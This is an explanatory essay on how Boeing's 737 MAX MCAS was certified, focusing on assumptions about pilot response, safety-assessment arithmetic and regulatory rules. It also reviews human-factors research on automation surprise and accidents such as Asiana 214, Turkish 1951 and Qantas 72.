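Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots. KNKT's final report on Lion Air 610, in passages that Satcom Guru reproduces, describes sessions in Boeing's full-motion engineering simulator in late 2012. The simulated faults were MCAS running to its full authority, which was 0.6 degrees at the time, and a movement equivalent to a three-second runaway. The pilots recovered from one runaway during a steadily tightening turn and from another in level flight.

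To create the fault, the engineers moved the simulated stabilizer at the rate and for the duration of an MCAS command. The trim wheel turned, the column became heavier and the nose went down, all of which pointed to the stabilizer. The engineers did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have triggered the stick shaker and made the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment report it reviewed included these effects. Boeing said it had wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to uncommanded MCAS operation, regardless of the cause.

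That explanation fits the usual method, since a functional hazard assessment does not consider causes. This works well for grading the effect on the aircraft, since a given stabilizer movement has the same aerodynamic effect whatever caused it, but less well for predicting what the crew will do, because the cause determines which other warnings they get. Unlike the pilots in the tests, the accident crews had to discover that they had a trim problem before they could deal with it.

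Another Boeing analysis, an internal study of how single and multiple failures spread through the aircraft, might have exposed the difference. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that, for angle-of-attack sensors, this study covered only what Boeing considered the worst case, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. Boeing already graded that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS. It made no new assessment of a single sensor giving false readings, which was more likely and had become more dangerous with MCAS.

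After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the stronger version in the motion simulator, and the hazard grade stayed the same. But the panel found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS software version after one that contained only the high-speed values. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case and saw no need to revise the system safety assessment.

When the panel used the engineering simulator in 2019, it also found that the manual trim wheel had no realistic resistance, so pilots flying the simulator could not learn how hard the wheel would be to turn in the aircraft.

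Human factors specialists could have questioned these tests, but the rules did not clearly require their involvement. Section 25.1302 requires that trained crews be able to safely use the equipment intended for their use in operating the aircraft. Boeing did not identify MCAS as having to comply, and nobody designed human factors tests for it. The section's wording fits background functions poorly because pilots do not operate them, even though the failure of such a function may demand more from pilots than most of the equipment they do operate.

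### A discount for unusual flight

The major grade applied to the *normal flight envelope*, the range of speeds and manoeuvres of everyday flying. In the wider *operational flight envelope*, which includes more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing graded the same failure as hazardous, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour should have applied. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had combined the failure rate with a probability of one in 1,000 that the aircraft would be in that part of its envelope.

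Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴. Satcom Guru points out that Boeing could therefore accept a malfunction rate of one in 10,000 hours for the hazardous case, ten times the rate it allowed for the major one. The panel objected that the factor of one in 1,000 came from a method intended for choosing handling tests, not for this kind of safety calculation.

Multiplying the two probabilities would be reasonable if the failure and the unusual flight condition were unrelated, since both would then rarely occur in the same hour. In its current guidance, the FAA tells applicants to confirm that such events are independent before multiplying their probabilities. Independence is doubtful for MCAS, because repeated nose-down commands could drive the aircraft out of its normal flight envelope.

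### An illustrative calculation

An example with illustrative numbers, not Boeing's, shows how much an assessment can depend on the pilot. Suppose a background function uses one sensor, which gives a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The result is catastrophic only if the pilot fails to respond in time.

If pilots fail to respond one time in ten, the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, or one per million flight hours. That is 1,000 times the usual limit of 10⁻⁹. To meet the limit, pilots could fail to respond at most one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴). The last column of the table assumes a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

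| Probability that the pilot fails to respond | Catastrophes per flight hour | Multiple of the limit | Expected in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 15 a year |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 3 every two years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 1 in about 7 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 1 in about 67 years |

An assessment that gives the pilot full credit contains none of these rows. The engineers grade the condition as major, which permits a rate of 10⁻⁵, and the single sensor just meets that limit.

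The assumed sensor rate is plausible. Satcom Guru gives the declared malfunction rate of an angle-of-attack sensor as 10⁻⁵ per hour, but puts the actual rate nearer 10⁻⁷. At the lower rate, the design would still meet the limit if the pilot failed one time in 100.

Even that is hard to reconcile with what happened. Of the three crews that met the MCAS fault, two lost their aircraft. If each crew had independently had a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least two of the three would have been about 3 in 10,000. With a one in 10,000 chance of failing, it would have been about 3 in 100 million. Three flights are too few to estimate the true probability of failure, but they are strong evidence that it was higher than one in 100.

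It would also be difficult to show through testing that crews fail no more than once in 10,000 times. For 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 crews in a row to respond correctly, all of them unaware of what was coming. A few sessions with test pilots can reveal that a response is difficult, but they are too few to establish that failure is rare.

### Why the single-failure rule asks for more

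If regulators regarded the outcome as catastrophic, the illustrative design would not comply even if a manufacturer could somehow prove the figure of one in 10,000. The ban on single failures applies whatever the calculated probability, so multiplying probabilities cannot satisfy it.

The FAA defines a failure as something that affects the operation of a component, part or element, and it classes an omission by the crew as an error. An error may cause a failure or influence its effects, but it is not itself a failure, so the pilot's mistake in the example does not count as a second failure. The sensor is the only component that fails between normal flight and the crash.

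Multiplying the probability of a sensor fault by the probability that the pilot fails to respond is also suspect, because it treats the two as independent. In the 737 MAX, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off warnings that distracted the crew. The assessment should use the probability that the crew fails to respond while those warnings are active, which may be much higher than for a trim fault alone.

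Regulators have to give pilots some credit for responding to failures, or they could not certify any airliner. An engine failure just after takeoff can end in a crash if the pilot does nothing, yet nobody concludes that twin-engined aircraft breach the single-failure rule. Giving credit is well founded for an engine failure because pilots know that it can happen, get distinctive cues and practise the response regularly. Pilots of the early MAX had no such preparation for a false MCAS activation.

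Under the rules, the applicant must therefore either satisfy the authority that pilots will respond, in which case the condition is no longer catastrophic, or change the design so that a single failure cannot cause it. The severity grades do not account for pilots who usually, but not always, respond. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to examine every major hazard for which crew action is a key protection, and to consider whether it could be catastrophic. Credit for the pilot's response makes the most difference in these cases.

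### The NTSB's findings and recommendations

The NTSB issued its report on 19 September 2019, while the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations were still under way. It did not wait for them because the process that had approved MCAS was still in use for other aircraft. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots' responses. It also concluded that manufacturers would benefit from a standard method for checking such assumptions, and that systems that showed pilots more clearly which action was most urgent would reduce confusion.

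The first conclusion is based on a condition in the FAA's older guidance. The guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately, partly because manufacturers also had to show that their controls and warnings minimized crew errors. Boeing had not examined all the alerts that could accompany an MCAS failure, so it had not tested whether the cockpit would help the crew choose the right procedure. But the guidance did not explain how to account for multiple alerts, and the NTSB feared that manufacturers had made the same omission on other aircraft.

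In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no way to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design, and described the existing qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory". The NTSB thought better methods had probably become available since then, but certification did not require them. The NTSB also compared the MAX accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

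The NTSB addressed seven recommendations to the FAA.

| Number | What the NTSB wanted the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Require Boeing to consider all possible cockpit alerts and indications wherever its 737 MAX assessments assumed an immediate, correct response to uncommanded control inputs, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed |
| A-19-11 | Require the same of manufacturers for all other US-certified transport aircraft |
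| A-19-12 | Notify other certifying authorities of A-19-11 and encourage them to consider whether it applies to their own processes |
| A-19-13 | Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to serious failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits |
| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for diagnostic systems that make failure indications clearer and put them in order of priority |
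| A-19-16 | Require such systems on transport aircraft |

None of these recommendations would end credit for pilot action. Five concern the evidence for it, and the last two would make a correct response more likely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, reporting three weeks later, was more specific about response times. Its members wanted the FAA to base these times on scientific studies that included the effect of surprise. Applicants would have to justify a time for each failure, accounting for everything else happening in the cockpit, and test pilots would have to wait that long before starting a recovery.

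### The record of the old assumptions

The assumptions about pilot response had a long record in their favour. The Joint Authorities Technical Review acknowledged that the standards had served the industry well for decades. It also credited the FAA's process with a major part in an exemplary safety record, with only one US airline passenger death in more than ten years. Satcom Guru is highly critical of the MCAS assessment, but notes that Boeing's assumptions about runaway stabilizers had worked on six families of airliner over 60 years. It also counts 30 cases of falsely high angle-of-attack readings on Boeing aircraft over 18 years, none of which led to a significant incident before MCAS.

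But on those earlier aircraft, pulling back on the column stopped the stabilizer from moving nose-down. A pilot who feels the nose drop pulls back instinctively, so the runaway stopped before anyone had diagnosed it. Boeing disabled this protection for the times when MCAS was active, so the pilot also had to use the trim switches to stop the movement. Boeing still assumed that pilots would do this just as quickly. The service record was good evidence that pilots pull back promptly, but much weaker evidence of how soon they would use the switches.

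The panel found that Boeing did not follow its own instructions for safe design, because it relied mainly on pilot action before trying to eliminate the hazard or add design protections and warnings. Boeing could fairly answer that it had followed FAA guidance and stated its assumptions in the assessment.

### The 2024 rule and guidance

The FAA's revision of section 25.1309 in August 2024 made only modest changes to the pilot's part in safety assessment. Most of the new requirements concern latent failures. The FAA made the ban on single failures that cause catastrophes explicit in the rule, but described it as existing industry practice. At the request of Boeing and the Brazilian and Canadian authorities, it also added that the crew must receive information about unsafe conditions in time to act. After a further Canadian comment, it clarified that this information must come from the aircraft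 and its systems, so documents and training do not satisfy the requirement.

The binding text became weaker in one respect. The previous rule required the safety analysis to consider the warnings the crew would get, the corrective action they would need to take and their ability to detect faults. The FAA moved this list into its guidance, which is not binding.

The FAA's guidance is now more demanding than the version Boeing used. In its 2020 certification reform law, Congress told the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA now wants applicants to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and recognizes that the number of failures they face may affect their performance. It warns that failures graded minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. An applicant that cannot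 validate a critical assumption should add margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat wrong. If Boeing had applied these steps to MCAS, it would have had to examine both the ten-second response and the alerts that accompanied a false sensor reading.

The guidance retains some of the old weaknesses. It calls for applicants to consider response time, but its provisions on crew action set no figures to replace the one-second and three-second allowances. Analysts may still assume that the crew will carry out an action if it is recognizable and manageable. When they check that a crew would notice a failure, they may also assume that every indication works except those affected by the failure. That assumption would have been wrong on most MAX aircraft, because the "AOA DISAGREE" message did not work.

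The FAA listed four NTSB recommendations, issued between 1999 and 2014, that the new rule addressed, but none of the seven from 2019. The closest to those seven, from 2014, asked for guidance and training to ensure that applicants identify and justify their assumptions about new technology. The 2024 guidance partly meets the aims of A-19-13 and A-19-14, but it relies on specialist review and case-by-case testing and does not provide a standard method for validating pilot response. The rule applies to companies seeking new approvals, whereas A-19-11 called for manufacturers to re-examine the assumptions behind aircraft already flying.

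## Whether pilots notice an automatic function at work or failing

Counting on a pilot to respond correctly means assuming that the pilot will notice something wrong, work out what it is and act. On two 737 MAX flights, the crews felt the column getting heavy almost at once but were slow to recognize the cause. The flight recorders show that the captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first MCAS command, but used the trim switches only after the command had run for ten seconds. The crew who flew the same aircraft the evening before also pulled back within two or three seconds, but took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and twelve MCAS commands, to use the cutout switches.

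### Mode changes that pilots miss

Most experiments on this subject concern autopilots and autothrottles. These are easier to notice than background functions because the pilot's main display shows their current mode. The mode determines what the automation is set to hold, such as a speed, an altitude or a rate of descent. The automation can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude.

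In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied *mode awareness*, a pilot's knowledge of what the automation is doing and will do next. They had airline pilots fly a complete simulated trip on the Airbus A320, then one of the most automated airliners. As on older aircraft, pilots made mode errors and the automation surprised them. But on the A320 there were more situations in which pilots could step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the A320's automation acted more independently and its parts were more closely linked.

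Eye-tracking helps explain such lapses. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens recorded where 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult automation events. The pilots watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, or notice when the automation changed mode. Sometimes they looked at the display but did not work out what the new mode meant for the aircraft.

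This way of dividing attention is sensible, since speed and altitude matter more from moment to moment than the name of a mode. But it means pilots often learn what the automation has done from its effect on the flight path. With a background function, they may have no other way to find out.

### Familiar failures at unexpected moments

Pilots practise certain failures every year, usually in the same form and at the same point in a simulator session. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how well this training carries over to unexpected events. They gave 18 active airline pilots a stall, a wind shear encounter and an engine failure on takeoff in a 747-400 simulator, sometimes as practised in training and sometimes less predictably. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar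 form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events surprised them.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review cited this experiment to challenge the FAA's assumed response times, noting that pilots took substantially longer than assumed to recognize and respond to even the expected events. It also cited three FAA studies in which private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. The faults in those studies resemble failures of background functions more closely than the events in this experiment do. A 1997 study included runaway pitch trim, and a 2002 study disabled the pilots' vacuum-driven instruments without announcement.

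Non-airline pilots fly and train less, so their times probably overstate the delay in an airliner. The 747 experiment is biased toward shorter delays because its pilots knew they were in a simulator, where something usually goes wrong, and had trained for every event. An airline pilot who encounters an undisclosed function has no such reason to expect trouble and has not trained for it.

### How often automation surprises pilots in service

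De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation Surprise* (2017), asking how often the automation had done something they did not expect. The pilots reported an average of about three surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten of the surprises they described had put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or altitude. Surprises were more common among less experienced pilots, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

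At that rate the 200 pilots would have had about 600 surprises a year, with fewer than 60 leading to an undesired state. Most surprises are therefore harmless, and pilots usually catch the rest in time. But the survey could count only events that pilots had noticed, so it would miss any case where a function acted without anyone realizing or a pilot put its effect down to turbulence. Voluntary reports have the same gap. Xu mentions about 105 reports connected with cockpit automation in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1988 and 1995, which is little help in estimating how often such events occurred.

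### Why the cues fail

Sometimes pilots get no cue that something is wrong because the automation is compensating for the fault. The Airbus A330's fuel system normally needs almost no input from the crew, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. In August 2001 an Air Transat A330 began leaking fuel from its right engine over the Atlantic. The system moved fuel forward from the tail tank as designed, which masked the leak and delayed the message warning the crew that the wing tanks were out of balance. When the message came, the crew followed the imbalance procedure and fed more fuel towards the leak. Both engines stopped, and the aircraft glided to a landing in the Azores.

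Pilots may also mistake a cue for normal behavior. Boeing expected pilots to notice unwanted trim by the turning of the trim wheel, but the speed trim system also turns the wheel on normal flights, so pilots are used to seeing it move without a command. Satcom Guru argues that these routine movements, together with the stall warning, made the MCAS malfunction hard to detect on all three flights. MCAS turned the wheel faster and for longer, but pilots could notice the difference only if they were watching the wheel or could hear it over the stick shaker. Similarly, before Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed in 2009, its thrust fell to idle at a point in the approach when the crew expected low thrust.

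Simultaneous alerts create a different difficulty, because each one points to its own explanation and may have its own checklist. *Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020), testimony by the father of a passenger killed on Ethiopian Airlines 302, quotes Captain Chesley Sullenberger describing a stick shaker that warned the aircraft was too slow while a loud clacker warned it was too fast. Sullenberger called both warnings false. The recorder data from the Ethiopian flight indicate that the overspeed warning was genuine by the time it sounded, which would have made the crew's task harder, since they had to believe one alarm and disregard the other.

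Finally, a pilot may see the cue clearly but misinterpret it because their *mental model*, their idea of how the aircraft works, is wrong. Xu analyzed automation errors using simulator results, pilot interviews, a survey and incident reports. Pilots generally knew how to operate the automation and erred mainly when they had to choose a procedure or reason about what the system was doing. Some lacked a complete model of it. Xu attributes this partly to training that concentrates on basic operation and partly to displays that do not show the automation's goals. The gap was larger for the first MAX pilots, because their model would not have included MCAS at all.

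### Asiana 214

The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 relied on a speed protection that was not active. On 6 July 2013 they were flying a visual approach to San Francisco in a Boeing 777 and were too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode that instead made the aircraft start climbing, because the altitude set for a possible missed approach was above them. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which in that mode put the autothrottle into "HOLD", where it stays on but no longer controls speed.

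The display showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The pilot flying believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. On the 777 it normally would, even from standby, but not in HOLD. With the engines at idle, the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103. The crew realized at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, but they began to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when it was too late. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

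The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, failed to monitor airspeed and waited too long to go around. It also cited the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. The crew could have prevented the accident by watching a working airspeed display, so the case for blaming them is stronger than for the MAX crews. But they were watching the display less closely partly because they trusted an automatic function to monitor airspeed for them. When a protection works nearly all the time, pilots have good reason to rely on it and few chances to learn about its exceptions.

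### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator has to do the remaining tasks and takes on two new ones, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

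People are poorly suited to monitoring automation and to taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Taking over requires practised skill, which declines with disuse, and an up-to-date sense of the system's condition, which people acquire by controlling it. The operator also has to take over when something unusual has happened and average skill may not be enough. The automation may even hide a growing fault by correcting for it, until the correction is no longer enough. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in training.

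The experiments support most of the steps in this argument. The 747-400 pilots monitored their automation poorly, and Casner and colleagues found that pilots coped less well when surprised than in training. The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found weaker manual skills, which is also consistent with the argument. Xu cites Strauch (2017), who concluded that the aviation industry had still not solved the problem more than thirty years later.

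Yet flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control on airliners with *envelope protection*, automatic limits that keep an aircraft within its safe range of speed and attitude, than on the previous generation. Airbus has an interest in that comparison, and newer aircraft have other advantages, such as better engines and terrain warnings. Still, automation seems unlikely to have made flying more dangerous overall.

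The two findings are compatible, because automation can make flying safer overall even if Bainbridge is right about its effect on pilots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that pilots face 100 difficult situations in a given period and mishandle one in 1,000, so the expected number of accidents is 0.1. Automation then handles 99 of the situations perfectly, but lack of practice makes pilots ten times worse at the one that remains. The expected number of accidents falls to 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, a tenth of what it was.

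For certification, the pilot's chance of failing in the situations still left to them matters more than the overall improvement. A safety assessment that relies on a pilot to correct a malfunction should use the one-in-100 failure rate for pilots who rarely practise, rather than the one-in-1,000 rate suggested by the record of pilots who handled such situations regularly. A malfunctioning background function can also create a new situation, as MCAS did, and the pilot's poorer performance then adds to the total risk.

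Bainbridge's argument does not imply that designers should always automate less. Xu cites experiments by Endsley and Kiris (1995) in which an intermediate level of automation, where the person still took part in decisions, avoided some of the loss of awareness that full automation caused. That remedy suits navigation or speed control, but not a damper or a stall-handling function, which has to act too quickly or too often for a person to take part.

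### The duty to warn of a failure

Section 25.672 of the US rules, in force since May 1970, covers stability augmentation and other automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the handling requirements. MCAS was such a system. The text, in the FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022), requires a warning for any failure that could make the aircraft unsafe if the pilot were unaware of it. The pilot must be able to recognize the warning clearly without watching for it.

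The MAX had a "SPEED TRIM FAIL" indication for the loss of the speed trim system, which included MCAS. Boeing classified the loss of MCAS as minor because the aircraft flies normally without it except near a stall or in extreme manoeuvres. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to consider requiring an alert to crews that their safety margins had shrunk. They noted that Boeing's certification tests with the system off had reached only 1.6 g in tightening turns and had continued stalls for only one second after the stick shaker activated. Boeing flew turns to about 2 g during the review and found nothing unsafe.

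Nothing warned the pilots when MCAS was acting on a false sensor reading, which was far more dangerous than losing MCAS altogether. The flight control computer had treated the reading as valid, so it had no failure to report. The rule's wording also leaves room for Boeing's assumption that pilots readily recognize uncommanded trim. If they do, they are never unaware of the failure, and the rule does not require a warning. A manufacturer can therefore use the same untested assumption both to lower the hazard grade and to omit the warning.

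### The alerting rule

Section 25.1322 governs how alerts should look and sound and which should take priority. The first version took effect in 1977 and prescribed separate coloured lights. By 2010 the FAA considered it outdated because newer cockpits combined lights, sounds, vibration and text messages, which better helped crews decide what to do. The replacement, set out in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011, about eighteen months before Boeing applied to certify the MAX.

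The MAX had to meet only parts of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had to work out which parts, and complained that the aircraft's certification data sheet did not make this clear.

| Paragraph | What it requires | Applied to the MAX? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Alerts identify the condition and any action needed, and crews can understand them even when several occur together | Yes |
| (b)(1) | Warnings for conditions that need an immediate response | Yes |
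| (b)(2) | Cautions for conditions that need immediate awareness and a later response | Through a separate requirement, equivalent to the 1977 rule |
| (b)(3) | Advisories for conditions that may need a later response | No |
| (c)(1) | An order of priority within each category, where necessary | Yes |
| (c)(2) | Warnings and cautions attract attention through at least two senses | No |
| (c)(3) | Crews can acknowledge and silence them, unless they must be continuous | Through a separate requirement |
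| (d) | The design minimizes the effects of false and nuisance alerts | No |
| (e), (f) | Standard colours, with limits on their other uses | Yes |

Boeing justified its exceptions partly by the risk of confusing pilots who flew both the MAX and the 737 NG, a real risk because many airlines operate mixed fleets. But one exception was to paragraph (d), which requires a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert when the alerting function has failed. The MAX crews had a false stick shaker running from takeoff and no ordinary control to stop it.

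Paragraph (a) did apply, including its provision on multiple alerts. Under U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) guidance, an applicant may have to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts to show compliance. Boeing had not examined the combination of alerts that a false angle-of-attack reading would produce with MCAS, so applying this paragraph more strictly might have helped as much as removing the exceptions.

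Many newer airliners have a central alerting system that lists messages on a screen in order of urgency, while the 737 still relies largely on separate lights. Flying reported that congressional investigators criticized the FAA for accepting Boeing's arguments against installing such a system on the MAX. In 2020 Congress barred the FAA, after December 2022, from certifying new airliner models without one. Congress then exempted the remaining MAX models, on condition that Boeing added a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

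### The crew interface rule

Section 25.1302 was meant to deal with the cockpit as a whole. According to Xu, an FAA study begun in 1999 found 35 human factors problems in the existing regulations and concluded that amending them one by one would not be enough. EASA adopted the new rule in 2007 and the FAA in 2013. It covers equipment that the crew use, and requires any behavior that matters to flying the aircraft to be predictable and unambiguous, and to let the crew intervene as the task demands. A function that resumes five seconds after the pilot corrects it, and keeps working when the pilot pulls back on the control column, would have been hard to defend under that rule.

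Nobody applied the test to MCAS. The certification data sheet lists section 25.1302 without exception, which implies that it covered the entire MAX, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part. The panel added that full compliance was impossible because the rule depends on an alerting system that meets section 25.1322. It wanted the FAA to clarify whether manufacturers may apply the rule only to the changed parts of a cockpit. It thought they should consider the whole cockpit, since crews use its equipment together.

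The rules are more specific for autopilots and autothrottles. The regulation on flight guidance systems in the eCFR requires an indication of the current mode, including any automatic transition, and does not accept a switch's position as sufficient. The equivalent for MCAS would have been a message that it was moving the stabilizer, but no such message existed. MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, when pilots had most reason to think that they alone were controlling the aircraft's pitch.

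## Known functions that depend on inputs the crew cannot see

The rules require an autopilot or autothrottle to display its mode, but not the source of the data that put it in that mode. In three airliner emergencies between 2008 and 2014, the crew knew about the function that caused the trouble, but it acted on a false input, and nothing in the cockpit linked that input to the aircraft's behavior. Nine people died in one emergency, and more than a hundred were injured in another. The third ended safely after the crew held the nose up by hand for nearly an hour.

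### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The Dutch Safety Board's report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), traces the aircraft's loss of speed to a radio altimeter, which uses radio signals to measure height above the ground. The 737 has two, one for each pilot's display. The autothrottle normally used the left one, whichever pilot was flying, and switched to the right one only if the left system detected its own error.

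On this approach the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and registered no error. The autothrottle is designed to idle the engines just before touchdown, when the height is below 27 feet and the flaps are at 15 or more. The crew had already set the flaps, so the false height caused the autothrottle to idle the engines while the aircraft was still far above the ground. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot, which had the correct height. As the speed fell, this autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path down to the runway.

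The pilots could see most of this. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and a third pilot, on board because the first officer was still in training, had pointed out the altimeter error. The main displays also showed the autothrottle's new mode, "RETARD". But the crew had not been told how the two were connected. The manuals they used in flight had no procedure for a radio altimeter error and did not explain how it would affect other automatic systems, and their training had not covered it.

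Idle thrust also looked normal at first, because the aircraft had to slow down and descend anyway. Air traffic control had turned it onto the approach close to the runway, so it met the glide path from above. The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash, and at 460 feet the stick shaker started. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled them back. When the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the stick shaker began, the aircraft had already stalled and was too low to recover.

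The Board found that the crew had failed to monitor speed and pitch or carry out the stall recovery correctly. Their airline's rules also required them to abandon the approach because they had not finished preparing to land by 1,000 feet. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the same inquiry, Dekker (2009) treated the accident as an automation surprise.

Boeing had considered this fault five years earlier, in 2004, when its Safety Review Board discussed two flights on which negative altimeter readings had triggered the landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing again gave credit for pilot action, this time for an aircraft already in service. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, it concluded that the fault was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had adequate warnings and could intervene in time.

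Many of these faults also went unreported. Flight data from several airlines showed several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported. Crews at Turkish Airlines did not report two similar incidents shortly before the accident because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground. None of the 550 flight safety reports the airline received from its pilots in 2008 mentioned the altimeters, although the airline had been raising the problem with Boeing since 2001.

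In 2004, Boeing added a warning to the guide that airlines consult before flying an aircraft with a known defect. If a radio altimeter was not working before departure, crews were not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for the approach and landing. No similar warning covered an altimeter that failed in flight. Boeing told the Board that an in-flight checklist has to start from a failure that an alert identifies, and this fault produced no alert. Under that reasoning, pilots would get less written guidance on faults that are harder to notice. The Board replied that Boeing could have issued a bulletin, its normal way of telling crews that a system may behave unexpectedly.

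The Board recommended that the FAA and EASA have the autothrottle's response to false height readings evaluated and improved "in accordance with the design specifications", which suggests that the existing response did not meet them. It also asked both authorities and Boeing to assess an audible low-speed warning and make it mandatory if it proved effective.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Among those whose seat belt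 use the investigators could establish, 31 per cent of people wearing a belt were injured, compared with 93 per cent of people seated without one.

The A330 has three air data units, which process sensor readings for the other systems. Two minutes before the first drop, unit 1 had begun to send brief false readings, or spikes, among its correct ones. Many of these spikes probably arose when the unit labeled the value of one quantity as another. The autopilot disconnected, false stall and overspeed warnings sounded, and caution messages kept reappearing. The crew could not tell from these signs that the unit's air data was wrong, and the signs gave them no reason to suspect that the fault could reach the flight controls. No procedure called for switching off the unit's air data, which was the only action that would have prevented the drop.

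The flight control computers had several defences against a bad reading. For most quantities they used the median of the three values, which ignores a single wild one. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, 2 and 3 could both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the accurate sensor. The computers therefore used the average of 1 and 2, with three safeguards:

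1. If any reading differed from the median by more than a set amount for over one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If reading 1 or 2 jumped away from the median, the computers stopped using live data and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. In normal operation, a rate limit kept the value from changing too quickly.

The gap was at the end of the 1.2 seconds. The computers then took one fresh average of sensors 1 and 2, without applying the rate limit or checking against sensor 3. A spike shorter than a second could start the holding period without getting the unit rejected. If another spike was present when the period ended, the computers accepted it. Airbus reproduced the first drop in a simulation that used this sequence:

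| Time after the first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | Angle of attack the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before it | Normal | 2.3°, the average of units 1 and 2 |
| 0 seconds | First spike | 2.3°, held from before |
| Less than 1 second | Normal again | 2.3°, still held; unit 1 not rejected |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Normal again | Falling gradually from 26° |

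If the angle of attack had really been 26 degrees, the aircraft would have been stalled, and two functions responded by pushing the nose down. High angle-of-attack protection, one of the aircraft's envelope protections, contributed 4 degrees of elevator movement. A correction for a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6 more. The rate limit, which normally kept spikes out, slowed the return to the true value. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect.

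After the first drop, the computer in charge detected a discrepancy in its elevator commands and gave up control, and a backup took over. This did not prevent the second drop, because the backup was running the same algorithm on the same data.

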